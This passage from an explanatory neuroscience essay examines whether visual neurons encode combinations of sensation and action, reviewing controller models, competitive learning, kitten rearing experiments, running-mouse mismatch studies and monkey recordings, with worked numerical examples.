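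Cisek's peaks have bump tuning, but the variables are usually properties of a movement, such as its direction, and don't include the expected sensation. *A Schema-Based Robot Controller Complying With the Constraints of Biological Systems* adapts his hypothesis and comes closer to the cluster account. Each schema in the controller covers a region of possible actions and predicts the result in one of the robot's senses. The robot then looks for actions with a high total predicted reward. A schema therefore connects a state, a range of actions and a result, but it is an engineered component, not a description of a neuron.

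Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher, focuses more on where a neuron's signals go. Antikythera's *Learning*, a chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), describes an usher who closes a theatre's doors after fifty people have entered. The usher does this because there were only fifty free seats, though an observer might think the fiftieth person caused the doors to close. He argues that learning similarly shapes a neuron according to the effects of its signals, so part of its function is to serve the cells that receive them. In *Ourselves*, a later chapter, he suggests that visual areas receive signals about eye movements because these signals help predict what the eyes will see next.

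This proposal leaves open which variables a neuron's firing depends on. A retinal cell could serve the visual cortex well by signalling only light. Agüera y Arcas himself describes units in artificial networks as detecting features, and he uses "cluster" only for similar images that lie close together in a network's activation space.

### The neuron as a controller

The most mathematically detailed theory comes from Dmitri Chklovskii's group. Moore, Genkin and colleagues (2024), in *The neuron as a direct data-driven controller*, propose that a neuron's output steers its future input towards a desired state. The output may feed back to the neuron through a few neighbouring cells, or through the animal's muscles, the outside world and the senses. Moore and colleagues expect the theory to apply mainly beyond the early sensory areas.

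In the simplest version, one number x describes the state of the neuron's surroundings and another number u is the neuron's output:

xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ + b·uₜ.

If the desired state is zero and output carries no penalty, the best output is u = −(a/b)·x. A neuron has no direct access to a and b, but it can use its history. Suppose a = 2 and b = 1, and the neuron has encountered two combinations of next state, present state and output: (2, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). The present state is now 3. Three times the first combination minus six times the second gives (0, 3, −6). An output of −6, meaning a drop below the usual firing rate, will therefore bring the next state to zero, which matches the formula.

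Moore and colleagues use the model to explain several facts about real neurons. For example, many synapses (the connections between neurons) get stronger if an input spike comes just before the receiving neuron fires, and weaker if it comes just after. The weakening is puzzling because a later input cannot have caused the neuron to fire. In the model, the later input carries information about whether the neuron's output had the desired effect. Moore and colleagues accept that each explanation is only circumstantial evidence, but argue that together the explanations strongly support the model. *Spiking neurons as predictive controllers of linear systems* also treats spikes as control signals.

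The combinations in this model contain a sensation, an action and the next sensation, as the cluster account requires. But the "action" is the neuron's own output, not a movement of the animal that the neuron signals. The output is also proportional to the state, so the response is a ramp. Moore and colleagues come closest to clusters when they speculate about more complicated surroundings, which behave roughly linearly only within a limited range of states. They suggest that a set of neurons could take turns as controllers, each handling its own region of states.

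### Rules and clusters

To state the cluster claim precisely, let

z = (s, a, s′),

where s is what the animal senses, a is what it does and s′ is what it senses next. Each of the three can be a list of numbers. If the result of an action is fully predictable, s′ is a function of s and a, and every possible z lies on a surface in sensorimotor space. O'Regan and Noë's contingencies describe the shape of this surface, whereas clusters are separate regions on it.

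An animal could therefore know a contingency without having any clusters. Someone walking towards a wall passes smoothly through every distance, and the same rule about the expanding image applies at each one. Clusters arise when behaviour or the surroundings make some combinations much more common than others. For instance, most kerbs are of similar height, and people step onto them in similar ways.

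Competitive learning is a simple way for units to find clusters. Each unit has a list of weights w that represents one point in sensorimotor space. For every new z, the unit with the nearest w wins, and only its weights change:

w ← w + η(z − w).

The learning rate η is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how far the weights move towards z. Suppose z consists of the height of a kerb in view, how high the foot lifts and how early it lands, each scaled so that 1 is the usual value for a kerb. Suppose also that η = 0.5, and that unit A starts with weights (0.6, 0.4, 0.5) and unit B with weights (0.3, 0.2, 0.1).

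| Event | z | Nearest unit | Its new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepping up a kerb | (1, 1, 1) | A | (0.8, 0.7, 0.75) |
| Walking on the flat | (0, 0.1, 0) | B | (0.15, 0.15, 0.05) |
| Stepping up another kerb | (0.9, 1.1, 1) | A | (0.85, 0.9, 0.875) |

Unit A moves towards the kerbs and unit B towards flat ground. A unit's weights w stop drifting when they equal the average of the points the unit wins, because the changes then cancel out over time. With a small η, they stay close to that average.

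This procedure also divides data that contain no clusters. If the points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two units settle at about 0.25 and 0.75, although there is no gap between the two halves. The result depends on how the variables are scaled. If z contains a thousand pixels and a single motor command, the pixels will largely determine which unit is nearest.

A unit can also win the competition without having bump tuning. With two units, the boundary between their regions is flat, and A wins everywhere on its side, including at (2, 2, 2), which represents a kerb of twice the usual height. To signal a cluster in the strict sense, A's activation would also have to fall as the input gets further from w.

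Cengiz Pehlevan and Chklovskii derived a more brain-like clustering network in 2014. Its objective is to make the similarities between its outputs match those between its inputs. If xₜ is the list of inputs at time t and yₜ is the list of outputs, the network minimises

Σ (xₜ·xₜ′ − yₜ·yₜ′)²

over all pairs of times t and t′, and no output may be negative. Suppose that there are two kinds of input and that x·x′ is 1 within a kind and 0 between kinds. A perfect match requires y·y′ = 0 for inputs of different kinds. Since no output is negative, the product can be zero only if no unit responds to both kinds. The units therefore divide the two clusters between them.

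Each unit in the network adds up its weighted inputs, subtracts inhibition from the other units and replaces a negative total with zero. Its learning rule is

w ← w + (y/D)(x − y·w),

where D is the running total of the unit's squared activity. When y = 1, this is the competitive rule with η = 1/D, so a unit learns more slowly the more active it has been. Pehlevan and Chklovskii showed that the network can sort its inputs into clusters and can also discover sparse features like those of Olshausen and Field's model. The same circuit can therefore produce cluster units or feature units, depending on the data. The network was meant for sensory data in general, but the rule would work in the same way if x were a point in sensorimotor space.

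### Does the preferred stimulus move?

Consider a unit that has already become tuned to a cluster. To keep the example small, it depends only on a stimulus s and an action a, and the next sensation plays no part. Its response is highest when both are 0.8, and it falls off on every side with σ = 0.4:

r = exp(−[(s − 0.8)² + (a − 0.8)²]/2σ²).

An experimenter measures the unit's tuning to the stimulus twice, once with the action at its usual value of 0.8 and once with the action at 0.2. When the action is 0.2, (a − 0.8)² = 0.36, which multiplies every response by exp(−0.36/0.32), or about 0.32. The tuning curve shrinks to about a third of its height, but its peak stays at s = 0.8.

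A feature detector whose responses weaken when the animal moves differently would give the same curves. Physiologists call this change in the curves' height a change of gain. The formula multiplies a factor that depends on s by one that depends on a, so no measurement of s, a and r can distinguish the two descriptions.

The two variables in a real cluster will often be correlated, because people lift their feet higher for higher kerbs. With a correlation of ρ, the bump stretches along a diagonal:

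r = exp(−[(s − 0.8)² − 2ρ(s − 0.8)(a − 0.8) + (a − 0.8)²]/2σ²(1 − ρ²)).

For a given action a, the response now peaks at s = 0.8 + ρ(a − 0.8). When ρ = 0.5 and a = 0.2, the peak is at s = 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5.

| Stimulus | ρ = 0, action 0.8 | ρ = 0, action 0.2 | ρ = 0.5, action 0.8 | ρ = 0.5, action 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.69 | **0.32** |
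| 0.8 | **1** | **0.32** | **1** | 0.22 |
| 1.1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.07 |

Both units respond at most a third as strongly when the action is 0.2, but only the second unit's preferred stimulus changes. A change of gain can't produce this shift, because it alters only the height of a neuron's tuning curve. If action changes only the gain, the result fits a feature detector and a sensorimotor cluster equally well, but a shift in the preferred stimulus is evidence against a detector of that stimulus alone.

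A neuron's preferred stimulus can shift with an action even if the neuron doesn't encode a sensorimotor cluster. If a neuron responds to light at one point on the retina and the eye turns 10 degrees to the right, the neuron's preferred position on a screen moves by the same amount. Experimenters therefore need to describe the stimulus as it reaches the receptors. A neuron could also respond to a fixed combination of stimulus s and action a, such as s − a/2. Its preferred stimulus would then shift with the action, but its peak response would stay the same. If the neuron encoded a correlated cluster, its preferred stimulus would shift and its peak response would also be lower when the action was unusual.

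The direction of the shift should also depend on the animal's history. Suppose an animal spends a long time in a virtual environment where a larger stimulus calls for a smaller action, so that the correlation between the two in its experience becomes −0.5. When the action is 0.2, a neuron tuned to the new cluster should have a preferred stimulus of 1.1, not 0.5. A neuron with a built-in combination of the two variables should not change in this way.

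Such experiments have to vary stimulus and action independently to show which of them drives the neuron. Moore and colleagues found the same problem in their model. When the output always followed the same rule, the controller could not adapt after its surroundings changed. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the output solved this by letting the controller observe the effects of different actions.

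The absence of a shift is weaker evidence than its presence. Simple competitive learning finds only the centre of a cluster, not its shape, so each unit's response is a round bump and its preferred stimulus doesn't shift with the action. Several such units could together cover a long, diagonal cluster, with a different unit becoming the most active as the action changed. For a single unit to show the shift, it has to learn how the variables vary together, as well as their averages.

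### Corners in a simulated room

A simulation shows how movement can affect what a network learns to distinguish. Kulak and Garcia Ortiz (2018), in *Representation Learning in Partially Observable Environments using Sensorimotor Prediction*, simulated a small robot in a square room with sides 50 units long. Five sensors measured the distance to the walls in front of it, up to 10 units away. At each step the robot moved forward by a random distance of up to 1 unit and turned by up to 30 degrees either way. If it came within 1 unit of a wall, it turned round.

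Kulak and Garcia Ortiz used a million steps of this behaviour, most of them to train networks to predict the next sensor readings. One part of each network turned the present readings into a list of ten numbers, the sensory code. Some networks also received the motor command, and some had a memory of earlier readings. Their prediction errors on new data from the same room were:

| | Without motor commands | With motor commands |
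|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 0.0374 | 0.0056 |
| With memory | 0.0359 | 0.0024 |

Motor commands greatly improved prediction, as one would expect, since the next readings depend on how the robot moves. Memory helped much more when the network also had the motor commands. The effect on the sensory code is more interesting. After training, the researchers divided each network's codes into 20 clusters using k-means, a standard method that assigns each point to the nearest of a chosen number of centres. They then plotted where the robot had been for a sample of the points in each cluster.

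The networks with and without motor commands both had clusters for walls at various distances and angles, but only those with motor commands had a cluster for corners, even though corners made up less than 1 percent of the data. Kulak and Garcia Ortiz found no corner cluster when they applied k-means directly to the sensor readings.

A small example suggests why motor commands help. Suppose a robot's sensor reads 5.0 at one place and 5.1 at another. At the first, turning left changes the reading to 3 and turning right changes it to 7. At the second, the results are reversed. Without the motor command as input, a network does best by predicting 5 in both places, so distinguishing them doesn't improve its predictions. If the network receives the command, it can predict the result exactly, but only if it distinguishes the two places. Similarly, a wall and a corner may produce similar readings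 that change differently when the robot moves.

Memory allowed further distinctions. The network without memory or motor commands put all moments when no wall was in range into one cluster. The network with both had several clusters for these moments, including one for a wall just behind the robot and another for a wall about 10 units behind it. The corner cluster and these memory clusters also worked in rooms with different layouts. A network trained in a room with two inner walls developed a cluster for the ends of walls, but one trained in a room with four inner walls did not. Kulak and Garcia Ortiz suggest that the robot encountered wall ends too rarely there because it spent long periods inside one compartment.

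This supports the idea that action shapes what a system learns, but it isn't an example of a sensorimotor cluster unit. The part of the network that computes the sensory code receives only sensor readings. The code therefore depends on the current readings, and on earlier ones where there is a memory, but not on what the robot does next, so it would fail the preference-shift test. The clusters also come from a separate analysis, with their number set to 20 in advance. That analysis uses all ten numbers together, so no single unit has to respond to corners.

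Alban Laflaquière and Nikolas Hemion applied a similar idea to objects in 2015, in *Grounding object perception in a naive agent's sensorimotor experience*. Their simulated agent started with no knowledge of its body or surroundings, and explored by moving and recording how its sensations changed. They proposed that an object is a network of sensorimotor transitions that stays the same when the object's surroundings change. For example, moving the gaze from one end of a cup to the other has the same result whichever table the cup is on.

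On this proposal, an object consists of many points in sensorimotor space and the movements that connect them. If each neuron signalled one cluster, recognising a cup would require either a group of neurons or another neuron that fired when any of them did. This other neuron might fire for the cup regardless of what the agent was doing, much as Hubel and Wiesel's complex cells respond to a line regardless of its exact position. Neurons that encode sensorimotor clusters at one stage could then produce something like an object detector at the next.

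### Seeing and recognising without acting

One objection is that animals can see without moving. Neurons in the visual cortex of paralysed cats responded vigorously to lines, and people can recognise a picture that appears too briefly for them to move their eyes. If a neuron's firing signals a combination of sight and action, it is unclear why sight alone should make it fire.

Because a bump has no sharp edge, the neuron may still fire when its usual action is absent. In the example above, an action of zero would reduce the peak to exp(−0.64/0.32), or about 14 percent of its normal height. With ρ = 0.5, the preferred stimulus would also fall to 0.4. Recordings from a motionless animal could then give a neat tuning curve with its peak in the wrong place. But this explanation works only for neurons that respond much more strongly during the right action. A neuron that fires as much in a still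 animal as in a moving one is more simply described as a feature detector.

O'Regan and Noë's theory allows a different reply. A perceiver can know, without moving, what would happen if she moved. The "action" in the cluster would then be one that the animal could take or expects to take. This fits Cisek's idea that neurons represent possible movements, but it makes the claim harder to test, because possible movements are harder to measure than actual ones.

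Action may also matter mainly during development. Cisek and Kalaska cite a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, in which kittens did not develop normal visual behaviour unless their own movements controlled what they saw. This is good evidence that action helps animals learn to use vision. But as in the simulated room, neurons shaped by this learning could still respond to the stimulus alone.

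A related problem is that people can recognise the moon, although they can do little with it. They can also recognise an apple whether they intend to eat it, throw it or leave it alone. Cisek accepts that some neurons may respond to an object regardless of its current use. In an email posted on a discussion forum as *Affordance Competition Hypothesis*, he describes a continuum from pragmatic to descriptive representations. A cell in the insula, a region involved in feeding, might respond to an apple only when the animal is hungry, while a cell in the inferotemporal cortex might respond to it in any context. He thinks descriptive cells are rare but useful, because they let an animal that isn't hungry remember where the apple is and come back later.

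Some people with limb apraxia, a disorder of skilled movement caused by brain damage, can name a tool but cannot show how to use it. *Limb apraxia and the "affordance competition hypothesis"* discusses Cisek's hypothesis together with the proposal that the brain has a separate visual pathway for identifying objects. If that proposal is right, the cluster account may be a good description of neurons that guide movement but not of neurons in general.

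### Could any neuron count as a cluster neuron?

The most serious difficulty is that the account may be flexible enough to fit every possible neuron, in which case it predicts nothing about any of them. For example, an edge detector that ignores action can be redescribed as a bump in sensorimotor space that is extremely wide along the action axis. The problem gets worse if one neuron may signal several clusters, because a sum of enough bumps can approximate any smooth tuning function arbitrarily closely over a limited range.

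The feature-detector account has a similar weakness, since its labels can also mention the animal, as in "a step that I am about to climb". Even the correlated bump can be described this way, because its formula is the product of a bump in s − ρa and a gain that depends on a. The shift rules out a detector of s alone, but not a detector of a suitable combination of s and a.

Researchers could make the cluster account testable by identifying the clusters before looking at the neural data. They could record what an animal senses and does during its ordinary life, and use half of the recordings to find clusters. They could then check whether the same clusters appear in the other half, and whether the gaps between them are deeper than in comparable data without clusters. Only then would they test whether a neuron's firing follows these clusters, using unusual combinations of stimulus and action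 that they had not used to fit the model.

Researchers should compare the cluster model with models based on the stimulus alone, on the stimulus with a change of gain, and on a ramp that depends on both stimulus and action. The cluster model would be preferable if it predicted the new responses better with a similar number of adjustable parameters. If researchers had to choose different clusters for every neuron after seeing its responses, describing those responses in terms of clusters would explain nothing beyond what the tuning curves already show.

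## Do an animal's movements change what its visual neurons signal?

In the best-known experiment on movement and vision, Richard Held and Alan Hein reared ten pairs of kittens largely in the dark (*Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior*, 1963). Each pair spent three hours a day inside a drum with vertical stripes on its wall. One kitten wore a harness and could walk around a central post. A bar connected it to a small gondola carrying the other kitten, so both went round together and saw much the same stripes, but only the walking kitten's view changed with its own steps.

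Held and Hein then lowered each kitten towards a table. The active kittens stretched out their paws before they touched it, but the passive kittens did not. They also tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a shallow drop under one side and a deep drop under the other. The active kittens stepped down on the shallow side, while the passive kittens showed no preference. The passive kittens could follow moving objects with their eyes. After 48 hours of walking freely in a lit room, they behaved normally on both tests.

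The experiment shows that seeing the stripes go by was not enough, but it leaves several explanations open. A kitten in a gondola may pay less attention than one that is walking. The passive kitten could also move its legs without changing what it saw, so it may have learned that the two were unrelated. In 1970 Hein, Held and Gower let kittens use one eye while they walked and the other while they were passengers. The kittens could later guide their movements only with the eye they had used for walking. Weak legs or slow general development are therefore unlikely explanations, but attention could still have differed. More importantly for the dispute over coding, all these tests measured behaviour, so the passive kittens' visual neurons could have been normal, with only their connection to the legs undeveloped.

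Researchers have to record from a moving animal to see whether movement affects its visual neurons. If movement only scaled a neuron's responses (a change of gain) or added a fixed number of spikes, the neuron's preferred stimulus would stay the same. Only a shift in the preferred stimulus would be evidence against the view that the neuron detects that stimulus alone.

### Running mice

In *Modulation of Visual Responses by Behavioral State in Mouse Visual Cortex*, Cristopher Niell and Michael Stryker (2010) recorded from V1 in mice that stood or ran on a freely turning ball with their heads held still. Most neurons more than doubled their response to a visual stimulus when the mouse went from standing to running. Their selectivity and their firing without a stimulus did not change. These results fit a change in gain, because an added signal would also have raised the firing without a stimulus.

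Niell and Stryker found no such increase in the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye, and concluded that the effect did not start in the eye. But *Locomotion modulates specific functional cell types in the mouse visual thalamus* (2018) reports that running changes responses in this nucleus, and *Walking humans and running mice*, a 2023 review, lists effects as early as the retina's output. The source of the gain is therefore less certain than it seemed in 2010, though that is a separate question from whether selectivity changes.

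Other neurons seem to add running speed and visual speed. Aman Saleem and colleagues, in *Integration of visual motion and locomotion in mouse visual cortex* (2013), recorded from mice that ran through a virtual corridor. Nearly half of the V1 neurons responded reliably to combinations of the two speeds, and their responses depended on a weighted sum of them. The weights differed between neurons but were usually positive. This is ramp tuning in a space that includes running speed as well as visual speed, and running doesn't change which visual speed is most effective.

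There is some evidence that movement changes which stimuli visual neurons prefer. *Action and learning shape the activity of neuronal circuits in the visual cortex*, a 2018 review, reports that running leaves orientation preference intact but shifts neurons in V1 and higher visual areas towards higher temporal frequencies, meaning more stripes per second. This shift would be expected if the neurons encode correlated sensorimotor clusters, because the scene normally passes faster when a mouse runs faster. The lower responses at rest also fit, since a mouse that stands still seldom sees the whole scene drift past. But the neurons might instead react more quickly when the mouse is alert, which would let them follow faster stripes. To separate these explanations, one would have to raise mice in a world where running slows the scene and test whether the shift reverses.

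In *Subunit-specific behavioral modulation of sensory tuning in the visual cortex*, Mayer and Młynarski (2026) analysed public recordings from the Allen Institute and found that running can change a mouse neuron's response to some stimuli more than to others. They attribute this to running affecting the neuron's inputs, or subunits, separately. Suppose one subunit contributes 10 spikes per second for slow stripes and another contributes 8 for fast ones. If running doubles only the second, the neuron's response to fast stripes rises to 16, and its preference changes from slow to fast. Changes in gain can therefore shift a neuron's preference if they act separately on its inputs. Such a shift would still show that the neuron's firing has no fixed visual meaning, but the neuron wouldn't need to have learned a combination of sight and action.

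A higher firing rate also doesn't always mean better information about the stimulus. *Reduced neural activity but improved coding in rodent higher-order visual cortex during locomotion* (2022) compared six visual areas in the Allen Institute's recordings and found that running can lower activity in higher areas while allowing the stimulus to be identified more accurately from that activity.

### When the scene stops but the mouse keeps running

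When an animal runs, the scene normally moves across its eyes, a motion called visual flow. In *Sensorimotor Mismatch Signals in Primary Visual Cortex of the Behaving Mouse* (2012), Georg Keller, Tobias Bonhoeffer and Mark Hübener tested what happens when running stops producing this flow. Mice ran on a ball through a virtual tunnel whose walls moved in time with their steps. Occasionally, the walls froze for a second while the mouse kept running. Some neurons in the upper layers of V1 responded strongly to these mismatches, and less strongly when the researchers replayed the same visual flow, including the stop, to a stationary mouse.

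Keller and his colleagues interpret the responses as prediction errors. *Visuomotor Coupling Shapes a Sensorimotor Circuit in Mouse Cortex for Visual Flow Predictions* (Attinger, 2018) sets out this theory in detail. In this theory, the brain uses its own motor commands to predict what the eyes will see. Error neurons signal the difference between the prediction and the input, while other neurons, called state units, represent the most likely cause of the input. Subtracting the predictable part makes it easier to notice an object that is itself moving.

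An error neuron is neither a detector of a visual feature nor a cluster neuron. Let m be running speed and v the speed of the visual flow, both in centimetres per second, so that v = m when the link is intact. Here are four possible neurons, with formulas chosen to give a highest response of 1 in the situations listed:

- weighted sum: r = (m + v)/40
- cluster neuron for ordinary running: r = exp(−[(m − 20)² + (v − 20)²]/200)
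- error neuron: r = max(0, m − v)/20
- detector of slow flow with a running gain: r = (1 − v/20)(1 + m/20)/2, for v up to 20

| Situation | m | v | Sum | Cluster | Error | Slow flow with gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing, still scene | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary running | 20 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Running, scene frozen | 20 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 1 | 1 |
| Standing, scene moves | 0 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |

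The cluster neuron fires when sight and action fit together as usual and nearly stops when the scene freezes, while the error neuron does the opposite. Mismatch responses therefore show that V1 combines vision with movement, but the neurons that produce them signal departures from a sensorimotor regularity rather than the regularity itself. If the theory is right, the state units are better candidates for cluster neurons.

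The last two columns differ only when the mouse stands in front of a still scene, and a real neuron's response to a still scene would probably fade within seconds. This makes it hard to tell an error neuron from a visual detector with gain. Muzzu and Saleem (2021), in *Feature selectivity can explain mismatch signals in mouse visual cortex*, argued that the supposed error neurons are detectors. They showed mice gratings (patterns of stripes) that drifted regardless of how fast the mouse ran and occasionally stopped without warning. Many V1 neurons responded strongly to the stops, and more strongly when the mouse was running. Each neuron responded most to stripes at its preferred orientation, and the responsive neurons tended to prefer slow speeds. Running forwards makes the scene flow from front to back, so an error signal should be largest when flow in that direction stops, but the responses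 showed no bias towards that direction.

Keller's group (Vasilevskaya et al., 2023) argued in response that mismatch responses can't be explained just by saying that running amplifies the response to stopped visual flow. Muzzu and Saleem (2023) replied in *Redefining sensorimotor mismatch selectivity in the visual cortex* that the usual measure was at fault. It compares a running mouse whose steps control the scene with a standing mouse that watches a replay, so the two differ in both running and control. Suppose stopping the scene produces 10 extra spikes in any running mouse, whether or not its steps control the scene, and 4 in a standing mouse. The usual measure gives a mismatch signal of 6, even though control contributes nothing. A fairer comparison is between two running mice, one with control and one without. Even this isn't decisive, because the mouse without control may still expect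 the scene to move with its steps.

Recordings from inside neurons favour the subtraction. Jordan and Keller (2020), in *Opposing Influence of Top-down and Bottom-up Input on Excitatory Layer 2/3 Neurons*, measured the voltage of single V1 cells in mice. In the upper layers, running and visual flow pushed a cell's voltage in opposite directions. A mismatch excited some cells and inhibited others, as expected if some calculate m − v and others v − m. Deeper in the cortex, they found no sign of a subtraction, and the two inputs worked in the same direction. The theory tends to place state units among these deeper cells, but a positive sum is again a ramp, so they have not turned out to be cluster neurons either.

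The responses are also too specific to be a general startle. Pawel Zmarz and Georg Keller found that a neuron responds to mismatch in a small part of the visual field. According to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Deviations From Expectations* (2016), the location of that part matches the ordinary map of visual space. In *Multimodal mismatch responses in mouse auditory cortex* (2025), Magdalena Solyga and Keller froze the scene for a second while recording from the auditory cortex. The neuron population there did not respond, and the mice changed neither their running speed nor their pupil size.

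### Raising mice without a link between running and vision

Attinger's thesis includes an experiment like the kitten study, but in mice and with recordings from neurons, which he, Bo Wang and Keller published in 2017. The mice lived in darkness except for sessions in virtual reality. The scene moved in time with their running for one group, as it would in a normal environment, and independently of their running for the other. The researchers then gave both groups a normal link between running and vision, briefly interrupted it, and recorded from V1.

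Widmer and colleagues (2022) reported that excitatory neurons showed no mismatch responses in mice raised without the link between running and visual feedback. The responses emerged after these mice first experienced normal visual feedback. Attinger traced the responses to a brief drop in inhibition. While the scene is moving, one type of inhibitory neuron suppresses the excitatory neurons. When the scene freezes, this suppression weakens, and the signal related to running drives the excitatory neurons.

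This is the best evidence from mice that experience of one's own movements shapes how V1 neurons respond. A visual detector with a built-in gain should respond to a frozen scene regardless of the mouse's history. To explain the result, Muzzu and Saleem would also have to assume that rearing changes the gain or the neurons' preference for slow flow. The result doesn't show that the brain uses the mismatch signal, or that the mice raised without the link saw the world differently.

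In *A Sensorimotor Circuit in Mouse Cortex for Visual Flow Predictions* (2017), Marcus Leinweber and colleagues tested something close to the reversed world proposed above. They recorded from axons that run to V1 from a frontal area involved in movement. When mice learned to navigate a virtual world with left and right swapped, the relation between the axons' activity and the mice's turns reversed to match the new visual flow. So the signal these axons carry to V1 reflects how a movement usually changes the scene, not just the motor command. The study did not test whether the preferred stimuli of V1 neurons also changed.

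### Fidgeting and brain-wide activity

In *Spontaneous behaviors drive multidimensional, brainwide activity* (2019), Carsen Stringer and colleagues recorded more than 10,000 neurons at a time in mouse visual cortex while filming the mouse's face. Even without a stimulus, the activity followed many separate patterns. Some could be predicted from facial movements such as whisking and sniffing, and similar signals appeared across the forebrain. When a picture came on, the movement signals continued, and the response to the picture added activity in largely orthogonal directions.

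Two directions are orthogonal if a change along one has no effect along the other. Suppose a grating makes two neurons each fire 5 spikes per second faster, while whisking makes the first fire 5 faster and the second 5 slower. The sum of the two rates rises by 10 for the grating and doesn't change with whisking. The first rate minus the second rises by 10 for whisking and doesn't change with the grating. Neither neuron alone separates the two, but a later neuron that added the rates would have a visual signal unaffected by whisking. This is the additive case at the level of the population, so it shows that movement signals are common in visual cortex but not that they alter what any neuron prefers.

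Simon Musall and colleagues (2019), in *Single-trial neural dynamics are dominated by richly varied movements*, reached a similar conclusion in mice making decisions for a reward. Movements that the task did not require, such as facial twitches, explained more of the moment-to-moment brain activity than the events of the task did. The researchers fitted a model that predicted brain activity from the stimuli, the task and all the movements, including required ones such as licking to report a choice. They then measured how much less of the variance the model explained without a given set of predictors. For example, if the full model explained 40 percent of the variance and the model without the unrequired movements explained 28 percent, those movements would uniquely explain 12 percent.

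This method attributes to movement any neural activity that only movement predicts, whatever the cause. If a mouse shifts its eyes when it fidgets, the image on its retina changes too, and a purely visual neuron will appear to respond to the fidget. The model also adds separate contributions from stimulus and movement, so a good fit provides little evidence about whether movement changes a neuron's preferred stimulus.

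The largest survey so far is *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, published in 2025 by the International Brain Laboratory, a group of 12 laboratories using one experimental design. It covers 621,733 neurons in 279 brain areas of 139 mice. A grating appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a small wheel to bring it to the centre. Signals about the grating appeared briefly in the classical visual areas and then spread to parts of the midbrain and hindbrain. Activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere. These results make it hard to argue that sensory and motor activity occupy separate parts of the mouse brain. But the survey has the same limitation as the earlier work, because a mouse that does the task well turns the wheel one way for left gratings and the other way for right ones. Sight and action therefore vary together,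 which makes shifts in neurons' preferences hard to detect.

### Do monkeys show the same effects?

Talluri, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Activity in primate visual cortex is minimally driven by spontaneous movements*, applied the mouse method to two macaques. The monkeys' heads were fixed, but they could move their arms, legs and bodies freely, and they often fidgeted. Cameras filmed the face and body while electrodes recorded 900 units in V1 and the next visual areas, V2 and V3/V3A. For part of each trial the monkey had to keep its eyes on a small spot, so the researchers knew what image was on its retina. At other times it could look anywhere.

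When the monkey looked around freely, movements uniquely explained more than 0.1 percent of the variance in 67 percent of the units. When it kept its eyes on the spot, only 5 percent of the units passed this low threshold. Fidgeting continued throughout, so the difference lay in the eyes. Further checks supported this:

- Only movements of the face, which include blinks and eye movements, explained more when the monkey looked around. Body movements explained almost nothing at any time.
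- Cutting the eye region out of the face video reduced the effect.
- With the eyes free, movement explained more when a unit's receptive field might have fallen on the room than when it fell on a blank part of the screen.

In the macaques, the stimulus and task explained about eight times as much variance as movement and slow drifts in firing combined. Talluri and colleagues contrast this with the visual cortex of Musall's mice, where uninstructed movements explained far more variance than the stimulus and task did. In the monkey tested for both, attention had about ten times the effect of movement, so the recordings were sensitive enough to detect modest influences.

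Monkeys fidgeting in a chair might not be comparable to mice running. In *Running modulates primate and rodent visual cortex differently*, Liska, Rowley and colleagues (2024) therefore trained two marmoset monkeys to run on a wheel while watching drifting gratings. They compared the marmosets' V1 activity with the Allen Institute's recordings from mice, using the same analysis for both.

| | Mouse | Marmoset |
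|---|---|---|
| Response to preferred grating, running divided by standing | 1.52 | 0.90 |
| Response to all gratings, running divided by standing | 1.40 | 1.01 |
| Units that fired faster during running | 69% | 22% |
| Units that fired slower during running | 10% | 20% |

These marmoset figures come from neurons that respond to the centre of the visual field. In two sessions, neurons that respond to the periphery fired about 13 percent faster during running, still a much smaller increase than in mice. The marmosets made slightly more and larger eye movements while running, but Liska and colleagues calculated that this would raise firing by less than 1 percent, so it cannot explain the small decrease at the centre. Their pupils were also about 8 percent wider, which suggests that running made them more alert. Many of the mouse recordings lacked the eye tracking needed to check the effect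 of eye movements. Mouse neurons have large receptive fields that can extend past the edge of the monitor when the eyes move, so some of the effect in mice may be visual.

That is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Mouse V1 receives substantial direct connections from premotor areas, unlike monkey V1. Acetylcholine, a chemical the brain releases during alertness, acts on different cells in the two animals. Monkeys also have many more visual areas, so mouse V1 may do processing that happens at later stages in monkeys. Talluri and colleagues point to large movement signals in the macaque's prefrontal cortex, so their result does not extend to the whole monkey brain.

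Neither monkey study let the animals move as they would in the wild. In *Active gaze behavior organizes V1 activity in freely-moving marmosets*, Li, Singh and colleagues (2026) fitted two marmosets with a head-mounted eye tracker and recorded 743 V1 neurons while the animals explored an arena. Most neurons fired less as the monkey shifted its gaze and more once its eyes settled on something new. These changes largely disappeared in complete darkness, although the monkeys kept shifting their gaze, which suggests that they were mostly not motor signals. Only 6 percent of the neurons tested in the dark still showed the decrease, and 10 percent the increase. In freely moving mice, by contrast, widespread suppression persists in the dark.

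Li and colleagues also measured what each neuron preferred while the monkey's head was fixed, then used a camera to work out what fell in the neuron's receptive field as the monkey moved about. Neurons fired considerably more after the eyes settled on something close to their preferred pattern. Preferences measured in a still animal therefore helped predict firing in a moving one, as the feature-detector account predicts. This also makes the older recordings from motionless monkeys less misleading about V1 than the mouse results had suggested. Li and colleagues did not look for small changes in preference between kinds of movement.

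None of these monkey experiments broke an established link between movement and vision, so they do not rule out prediction errors in primates. Solyga, Zelechowski and Keller (2026), in *Visuomotor mismatch EEG responses over occipital cortex of freely moving human subjects*, used virtual reality and scalp electrodes to look for them in people, and report mismatch responses over the back of the head, where the visual areas lie. A scalp electrode picks up the combined activity of a huge number of cells, so the signal could come from V1 or from later areas, and it cannot show how any single neuron is tuned. Researchers could find out whether the difference between the species extends to mismatch by recording from V1 in a marmoset whose running controls the scene, and freezing the scene as it runs.

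## Which neurons respond to a sight and an action together?

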